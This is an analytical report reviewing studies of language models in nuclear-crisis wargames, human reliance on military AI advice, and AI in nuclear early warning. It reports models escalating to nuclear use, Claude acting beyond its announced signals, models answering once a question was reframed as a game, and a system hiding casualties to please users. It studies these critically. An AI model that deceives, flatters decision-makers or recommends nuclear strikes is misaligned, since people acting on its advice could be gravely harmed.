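Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so one had many more warheads and the other a much larger army.

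On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the actions' descriptions. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

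Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, so its rival saw what looked like a deliberate escalation.

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
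|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The study is best known for the claim that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but the paper gives that figure for two different things. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". The other is the share with some tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets.

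The second figure counts a game if either side reached that level, so it is higher than the rate for any one model. It may also include games without a nuclear strike, because two of the actions above 450 are threats. The 95 per cent is a share of games, not decisions. Very few of those games ended in all-out war.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, after it was told in the prompt that the side that struck first would probably survive. The other two cases came from the accident rule, which escalated choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike in one case and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

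The ladder also included eight concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne finds the absence of concessions alarming, but a side that conceded while its rival escalated would lose more territory, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede.

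The rules gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons as well. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat. Using a tactical weapon therefore made later threats more valuable. The models did not see these values, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. The rival reduced its own level of escalation on the next turn after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level or above. How far a game escalated also depended heavily on which model was playing. In an alliance dispute, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh.

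Payne also reports deliberate deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Under the rules in the paper's appendix, each side saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal could not mislead the rival on the same turn, although it could shape what the rival expected later.

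### The deadline effect

GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, the median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of these games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median rose to 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning, and it won six out of eight games. Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

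Accidents explain only part of the increase. Replacing the two accidental wars with the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers its median in the deadline games to just under 800.

A deadline gives a losing player good reason to escalate. In Jervis's repeated games, restraint is worthwhile because players don't know which round will be the last, and a deadline removes that uncertainty. After the final turn, the rival can't respond and the losing player can't recover. GPT-5.2's output included this reason for using a tactical nuclear weapon when it was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals. In another game, Claude was close to winning with two turns left and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

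However, the experiment cannot show that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. In one of the prompts for the deadline games, success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat could mean the leader's execution, and "all options must be considered". Models may have escalated in response to this wording rather than the deadline.

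Payne says in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, but he thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadlines. The contest over minerals offers some support for this. The stakes in its prompt were economic and technological decline rather than death, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one game and 725 in the other. But the winner took everything, which would also encourage a gamble. A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times, with and without a deadline.

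More games would also help, because each pair of models met only six times, mostly in different scenarios, and a few unusual choices could change the results. Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk" and compares GPT-5.2 to Jekyll and Hyde, but 21 games are too few to establish that the models consistently behave this way.

### Single decisions with no game to win

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked models to recommend what a named country should do. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. It had no score to maximise and played no further turns.

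The researchers varied the countries and some of the wording, then gave each version to eight models five times, with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers. The models were versions of Claude, DeepSeek, ERNIE, Gemini, GLM, GPT, Llama and Qwen.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their escalation answers. Random choice would have produced a rate of 40 per cent, because two of the five options were nuclear. Nearly all of the models' nuclear answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but they worry that software that offers nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

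Repeating a question often changed the answer. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

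The country in the scenario mattered more than the added wording. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences do not necessarily show bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The study had no neutral standard for deciding which differences were justified.

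Some prompts included sentences that described the country's survival as at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences significantly increased the rate of nuclear choices in three of the eight models, by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and GLM and about 8 for DeepSeek. The small effect on GPT-5.2 suggests that mentioning national survival was probably not enough by itself to make the model's behavior change so much in Payne's deadline games, although his prompts were much more forceful.

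The models' behavior varied with the kind of decision they faced, so a single label such as "hawk" would leave out much of it. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Nearly all the models almost always advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

The fixed options may have made the models look less cooperative than they were. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of prompts with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. They also chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, where most of their proposals resembled one of the original options with something added, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

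### A different language, a different decision

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether models make the same choice in different languages. The test uses a board game in which two fictional countries compete for a resource, and the model advises the only one with nuclear weapons in the final round. It can recommend a nuclear launch, which would win the game at once with no possibility of retaliation, or a lower level of pressure. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expect to win. The prompt never mentions civilians or morality.

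Touchent tested nine models in versions of a crisis where the country was losing, tied or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Tied, English | Tied, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
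| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test, where the country was already winning, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. When the question was in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if it reasoned in English and 37 per cent if it reasoned in Japanese. When the question was in Japanese and Sonnet reasoned in English, it launched in 80 per cent.

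Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may draw attention to victims. Japanese has everyday compound words for people, pianos and streetcars hit by the atomic bombs, where English needs a phrase. This explanation is hard to test because outsiders cannot inspect the models' training data. The models also almost never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki when explaining their choices.

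Even in English, answers that used moral language tended to be more restrained. When the country was already winning, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 English answers that used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Sonnet wrote the explanation and the decision together, so this does not show that moral reasoning caused the restraint. A simple experiment could help test this by asking models to assess the harm to people before making any recommendation and seeing whether fewer launch.

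Changing the language would be an unreliable safety measure. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Portuguese raised Opus's launch rate from 0 to 30 per cent when the countries were tied. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese even when it was already winning. In that situation, telling Sonnet to write its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, a change as large as most of those between languages.

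Claude also translated the prompts, so differences in wording could explain some of the results. They cannot explain the fall from 93 to 37 per cent, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

### Why the results differ

Closely related models look cautious in one study and reckless in another. The columns below measure different things, but the contrast is still striking.

| Model | Payne: games reaching tactical nuclear use | Jensen and colleagues: escalation answers choosing nuclear use | Touchent: launch rate in English |
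|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Under 2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 86% (version 4) | 0% (version 4.5) | 40–97% (version 4.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 1.9% | 53–100% |

Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use by game, which makes it look more common. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player counted as having used nuclear weapons if it did so even once. A player with an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games. To match the rates in Payne's study, the chance would have to be about 6 to 12 per cent a turn, so counting by game does not explain the whole gap.

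The results also depend on the goal the model is given. Payne's rules reward the side that escalates further, and Touchent's prompt instructs the model to win. In Touchent's game, launching guarantees victory and carries no penalty, so it is the correct move. GPT-5.2 wrote in one of its Japanese answers that the game attached no penalty to launching. A high launch rate in this game is worrying because it shows that a model will follow an amoral objective as far as a nuclear launch, but it does not show that the model prefers nuclear war.

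A study's findings also depend on the options it gives the models. Payne let the models make concessions, but at a penalty. Touchent removed the danger of retaliation, which is the main reason nuclear states normally hold back. Jensen and colleagues offered one way to avoid escalation and four ways to escalate, with no separate option to consult allies or ask for more information, either of which a real adviser would often recommend first.

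### Whether real stakes would change the choice

Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a game. This makes it hard to know whether the launch rates show what the models would advise in a real crisis or just how they play board games. Refusals also offer little protection, because an official could reword the request in the same way without meaning to get around a safeguard.

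Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. The models still escalated. But they may not have treated the scenario as real, since its nations were named after colours, and researchers cannot establish whether they did by asking them.

Models also sometimes treat the story as a set of orders. In one of Payne's games, the scenario said that the opportunity might not come again. Claude called this an "instruction" and concluded that it had to press its advantage. A human player might do the same in a wargame but behave differently in office. Even Lamparth's comparison of models with human experts was based on a game in which no lives were at risk.

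One reason to take the games seriously is that Rivera and colleagues expect military users to give models goals and background information, much as the experiments do. They also cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often. One proposed explanation is that the computers did not account for the moral and human consequences of war. Touchent's prompt also left out these consequences, and an official writing a prompt in a hurry could do the same.

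The exact percentages are probably a poor guide to a real crisis. The instability is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in both games and single questions, with fixed options and with free answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, and those may be steadier. But greater capability does not seem to guarantee restraint. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus launched in 90 per cent of English runs when its side was losing, while Haiku, a smaller model, launched in 10 per cent.

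### Advising and deciding

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes giving those decisions to LLMs. A model that could launch weapons itself would be far too dangerous even if it wrongly chose nuclear use in only one of a hundred crises.

An AI adviser can do harm in less obvious ways, such as by adding a nuclear threat to a short list that would otherwise not have included one, describing a compromise as weakness, or supplying arguments for a decision that someone has already made. When Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times with the same model, nearly a quarter of the prompts produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice, so an official who wanted support for a nuclear threat might get it just by asking again.

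Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, changing the order of the options and testing different countries. They also recommend testing each complete system separately, because its instructions, documents and tools may change how the underlying model behaves. An advisory system built on an LLM could run some of these checks automatically and show officials how much its answers vary, instead of presenting only one of them.

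Prompt writers also have to choose the goal carefully. Telling a model to "win the crisis" invites the behaviour seen in Payne's and Touchent's games, while "avoid escalation" may not help if it comes last on a list of priorities, as it did in Lamparth's experiment. A better prompt would probably state what the government wants to protect, include the harm each option would do to people and allow compromise. Developers would still have to test it under a deadline and in every language their users work in, and those tests would not show how much weight a frightened official would give to the answer.

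## How people act on AI advice in a crisis

A model's recommendation to strike does damage only if somebody acts on it. First a user has to read it, decide how far to believe it, perhaps check it, and pass it to someone with the authority to give an order. People can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is right. Either can make a crisis worse, depending on the advice.

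### How a chatbot's mistake reached a boarding party

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the story, which CNN first reported in September. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. Its answer, which drew on public sources and classified intercepts, wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered where the claim had come from and called off the operation.

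The analyst knew that the claim came from a chatbot. The commanders received a report that was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and they treated it as accurate. They may have been trusting a colleague's report rather than a machine. Teaching commanders to be wary of AI would not help much if nobody tells them when they are reading its output.

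A human check stopped the operation, but only at the last moment. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites experts who told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

The evidence for this is thin. It rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. But China had agreed to that search, and an armed boarding in the middle of a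 war would have been much riskier.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students with the aid missed 41 per cent. When the aid gave an instruction that their instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Researchers call the first type of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission.

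Air defence crews have trusted machines both too much and too little. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

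How much people know about AI affects whether they rely on its advice too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Over-reliance, known as automation bias, appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

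Kahn and her co-authors later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

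In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. These figures adjust for sex, age, background in AI, trust in it and performance in practice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, and responding to such labels is useful only if the testing was done honestly.

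Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so participants must have kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those. Cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so most of the answers they kept were probably already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

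The public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so it was sensible for them to take advice. The cadets were volunteers and took part three years after the public did. Most importantly, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship read the AI's finding first, which leaves more room for automation bias.

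People can also rely on AI too much and too little in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. A commander could likewise distrust a system in general and still not look hard for evidence that it was wrong.

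### Israeli soldiers in an experiment and in Gaza

The most realistic test of military targeting advice provides evidence against automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI decision-support system, software that gathers information and proposes options or targets to a human decision-maker. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Giving participants more detail about the information eliminated this difference.

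Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, calls this a single study with clear limitations. The study compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, so it doesn't show whether participants could spot a bad recommendation from either. Soldiers judging a few cases in an experiment are also under less pressure than soldiers working through a long list in a war.

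An April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, describes a very different attitude toward a real Israeli system, Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked up to 37,000 as suspects. Commanders chose the score at which a person became a target, so lowering it made the list longer. The officers said staff got permission to use the list widely after they checked a sample by hand and found about 90 per cent of the identifications correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

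The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. *JUSTICE*, an Israeli legal journal, likewise says only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders have no records of individual decisions that would settle the matter.

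In both accounts, the operator's superiors made the most important choice. If one identification in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve the whole list in just over 200 hours. At an hour per name, it would take 18 people working full time about a year. By choosing to use such a list quickly, an army limits how carefully its staff can check it. An operator who approves a name in seconds may be obeying orders rather than showing automation bias, and better training for operators would not change those orders.

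Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about trust. In his illustration, a traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could propose 50 a day. The laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but do not require them to, and armies have often held back partly because they could not attack everything. He argues that AI removes this limit. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would have been more restrained without AI. Lavender is also weak evidence about how wars begin, because Israel was already at war when it used the system.

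### When people are more aggressive than the AI

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, is the more dangerous mistake if the machine advises restraint. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game played at George Mason University in December 2023, using an adapted version of a Stanford wargame about Taiwan. A team of people acted as the US National Security Council, and an AI system made its own recommendations for the same crisis. The people were proactive and at times aggressive in trying to influence China, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more defensive. This was one game with one team, and the models tested since have often recommended force.

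In a similar exercise, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) offered experts in a simulated Taiwan crisis a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, rather than trusting it blindly or rejecting it outright. Careful users should ask these questions, but doing so takes time, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that AI can raise as many questions in a crisis as it answers.

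Other wargames focus more on AI-enabled weapons than on AI advice. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has studied AI and escalation for several years by having people play the nations on both sides of a crisis. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 press article, reports that her scenario now feels "a little bit less like science fiction" to her than it once did. She also worked with Lamparth and colleagues on the game about Chinese militia boats. The expert teams' choices in that game offer some evidence of how people handle an AI-enabled weapon that misfires, but not of whether they would obey an AI adviser.

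In the RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran a wargame in which the United States and its Asian allies confronted China and North Korea, and both sides had advanced autonomous systems. Players changed how much freedom they gave their machines to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. A rival may misread such a signal. DefenceTalk's article of the same name, which reprints some of the findings, explains that deterrence used to be mostly about people understanding other people. With autonomous systems, people also have to understand machines, and machines have to interpret people and one another. A single wargame can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

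### Whether AI amplifies the weaknesses of human judgement

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026 that AI can amplify known weaknesses of human judgement. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern stops growing as the number of victims rises. Another is "virtuous violence", in which people come to see killing as morally right. Both occur without AI. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it spared 20,000 American soldiers. Raising the expected number of civilian deaths from 100,000 to two million barely changed the level of approval.

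A decision-support system could make this worse by reducing those deaths to one number among many on a screen, and it could also understate that number. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, and gives the example of a system that plays down civilian casualties because an accurate estimate would hinder the mission. A leader who already leans towards a strike would then get apparent confirmation from a source that seems neutral.

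The experiments support only part of this. People with a little knowledge of AI tend to over-trust it, and people work less hard when it sounds confident. But the Israeli personnel became more wary of the AI system when more civilians were at risk, whereas numbing by machine would have made them less wary. In the George Mason game, a team that followed the AI would have acted more cautiously. AI therefore seems likely to amplify a leader's bias when its output favours what the leader already wants, and could dampen the bias when it does not. Slovic (2026) goes further in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, saying that AI's deceptions and those of our own minds may make nuclear wars inevitable unless governments eliminate the weapons. These experiments do not come close to establishing that, but none of them tested a frightened head of government.

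### Why a human in the loop may change little

Governments often respond to worries about military AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each important decision. That person can stop a mistake only if they have information that did not come from the system, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. The commanders in the Chinese ship case had the authority but did not know that a chatbot was involved. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's operators had almost no time. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what the phrase would mean if a president learned about a crisis only from screens driven by GPT. The president would still make the final decision, but would base it entirely on facts the AI had chosen.

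A more accurate system can also make the person checking it less useful. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases and an officer reviews 20 a day, the officer will see an error about once every two working weeks. It is hard to keep checking closely after months of finding almost nothing. Critics of AI targeting also warned at a hearing in Washington that there may be no time to check at all (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

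Adding more people does not necessarily prevent these mistakes. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems an automated aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that shared models will also make officers think alike, so that nobody notices what the models miss. Their argument is theoretical rather than experimental, but the basic point is sound, because two analysts who ask the same chatbot the same question have not produced two independent sources.

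### Safeguards that have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that training helps. The 2000 experiment with crews found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The West Point results also fit this idea, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that such training could be effective, but that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. A short course might backfire, because over-trust was most common among people who knew only a little about AI. This matters for the Pentagon, which announced in January 2026 that it would make AI tools available to about three million military and civilian staff.

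Requiring users to form their own judgement before they see the AI's looks more promising. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that reviewers of nuclear plants gradually lose their independence if they routinely see an AI's output before making up their minds. In a 2021 experiment on advice about meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before it showed the AI's. Participants liked these versions least, so an army would probably have to make them compulsory. Choosing a target is also very different from choosing a meal, so the effect may not be as large.

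Explanations are a less reliable remedy. They made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the system's information, which helps only if the information is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most useful if it lets the user check the claim against another source, such as the original cargo manifest.

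Commanders can ask someone to argue against an AI system's recommendation. Studies of group decisions give this practice some support, but in 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who truly disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one told to play devil's advocate. An assigned dissenter who relies on the same AI system as everyone else would probably add even less. It may be more useful to protect officers who object on their own initiative and give them access to the raw intelligence.

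CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint an officer to record AI errors and report them to a higher authority, much as the services already report accidents. No experiment has tested this recommendation, but it addresses a clear gap. If similar errors had occurred before the one about the Chinese ship, a shared record might have led somebody to question the report before the aircraft took off.

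An organisation's incentives may matter as much as its training. Skitka and her colleagues also found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for their response speed. An army that judges its targeting staff by how quickly they work through a list therefore gives up one of the few safeguards with experimental support.

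## Nuclear warning, hidden forces and automated retaliation

Nuclear-armed states refrain from attacking one another largely because they expect retaliation. A state can protect its ability to retaliate by spotting an attack before it lands, by hiding enough weapons that some survive, or by arranging for a launch even if its leaders are killed. AI could affect all three methods, and some of the changes would make nuclear war less likely.

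### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko indicated that the United States had launched several long-range missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He suspected a fault because the attack was oddly small and ground radars had picked up nothing. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024), he reported a malfunction, though other accounts say he did not report the alarm at all. Either way, he did not report an attack. The alarm was false, apparently caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

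Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. But Soviet leaders were on edge that month after one of their fighters shot down a Korean airliner, and Petrov later called his decision a 50-50 guess.

Depp and Scharre argue that Petrov drew on a sense of context that automated systems often lack. His two reasons would be easy to program, though. A rule to distrust any warning of a small attack until radar confirms it would have caught this false alarm. But the next one may look completely different, and it is much harder to program a response to a fault that nobody has thought of.

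### How often an alarm is real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10 million, and the sensors never miss one but raise a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over 10 million days, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms and detect one real attack, so about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, there would still be ten for every real attack, and only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

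Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and it rises in a crisis. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real under different assumptions.

| Daily chance of attack | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in 1 million days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% |

The same alarm is much more credible in a crisis, but false alarms are probably also more common then because more aircraft and missiles are on the move.

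AI could make false alarms less common. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software, under development by the American arms company Northrop Grumman in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so checking sensors may be especially useful.

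Developers can train such programs on plenty of data, because countries regularly test missiles and launch rockets into space. But they have almost no data on the question Petrov faced, which was whether a launch meant war. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on. They add that an enemy could corrupt the training data, and that users may not be able to tell why a model reached its conclusion.

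The wording on the screen also matters. In an example from Depp and Scharre, software that detects a missile being fuelled could display either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the sensors picked up and might lead an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is a guess about the other side's intentions.

The example above also assumes that the sensors never miss an attack. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the system might then miss a small or stealthy strike. AI could ease this trade-off by extracting more information from the same data. However, Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing such a strike could push states to adopt AI faster, which is most dangerous when the systems are immature or poorly tested.

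A second, independent sensor would help more than a hundredfold improvement in the first. If each of two sensors raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, both will do so on the same day once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would be real about 91 per cent of the time, even on the lowest estimate of the chance of attack. The United States already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars.

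This protection depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If one in a hundred false alarms has a cause that triggers both sensors, the figure drops from 91 to 9 per cent. A single AI model that interprets data from both sensors could be such a cause. Depp and Scharre therefore ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

Better technology could also make people less careful, and this automation bias could more than cancel out the technical improvement. The risk of launching on a false alarm is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people believe one. If false alarms become 10 times rarer, but officers who have learned to trust the system become 50 times more likely to believe one, the risk grows fivefold.

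### The search for hidden weapons

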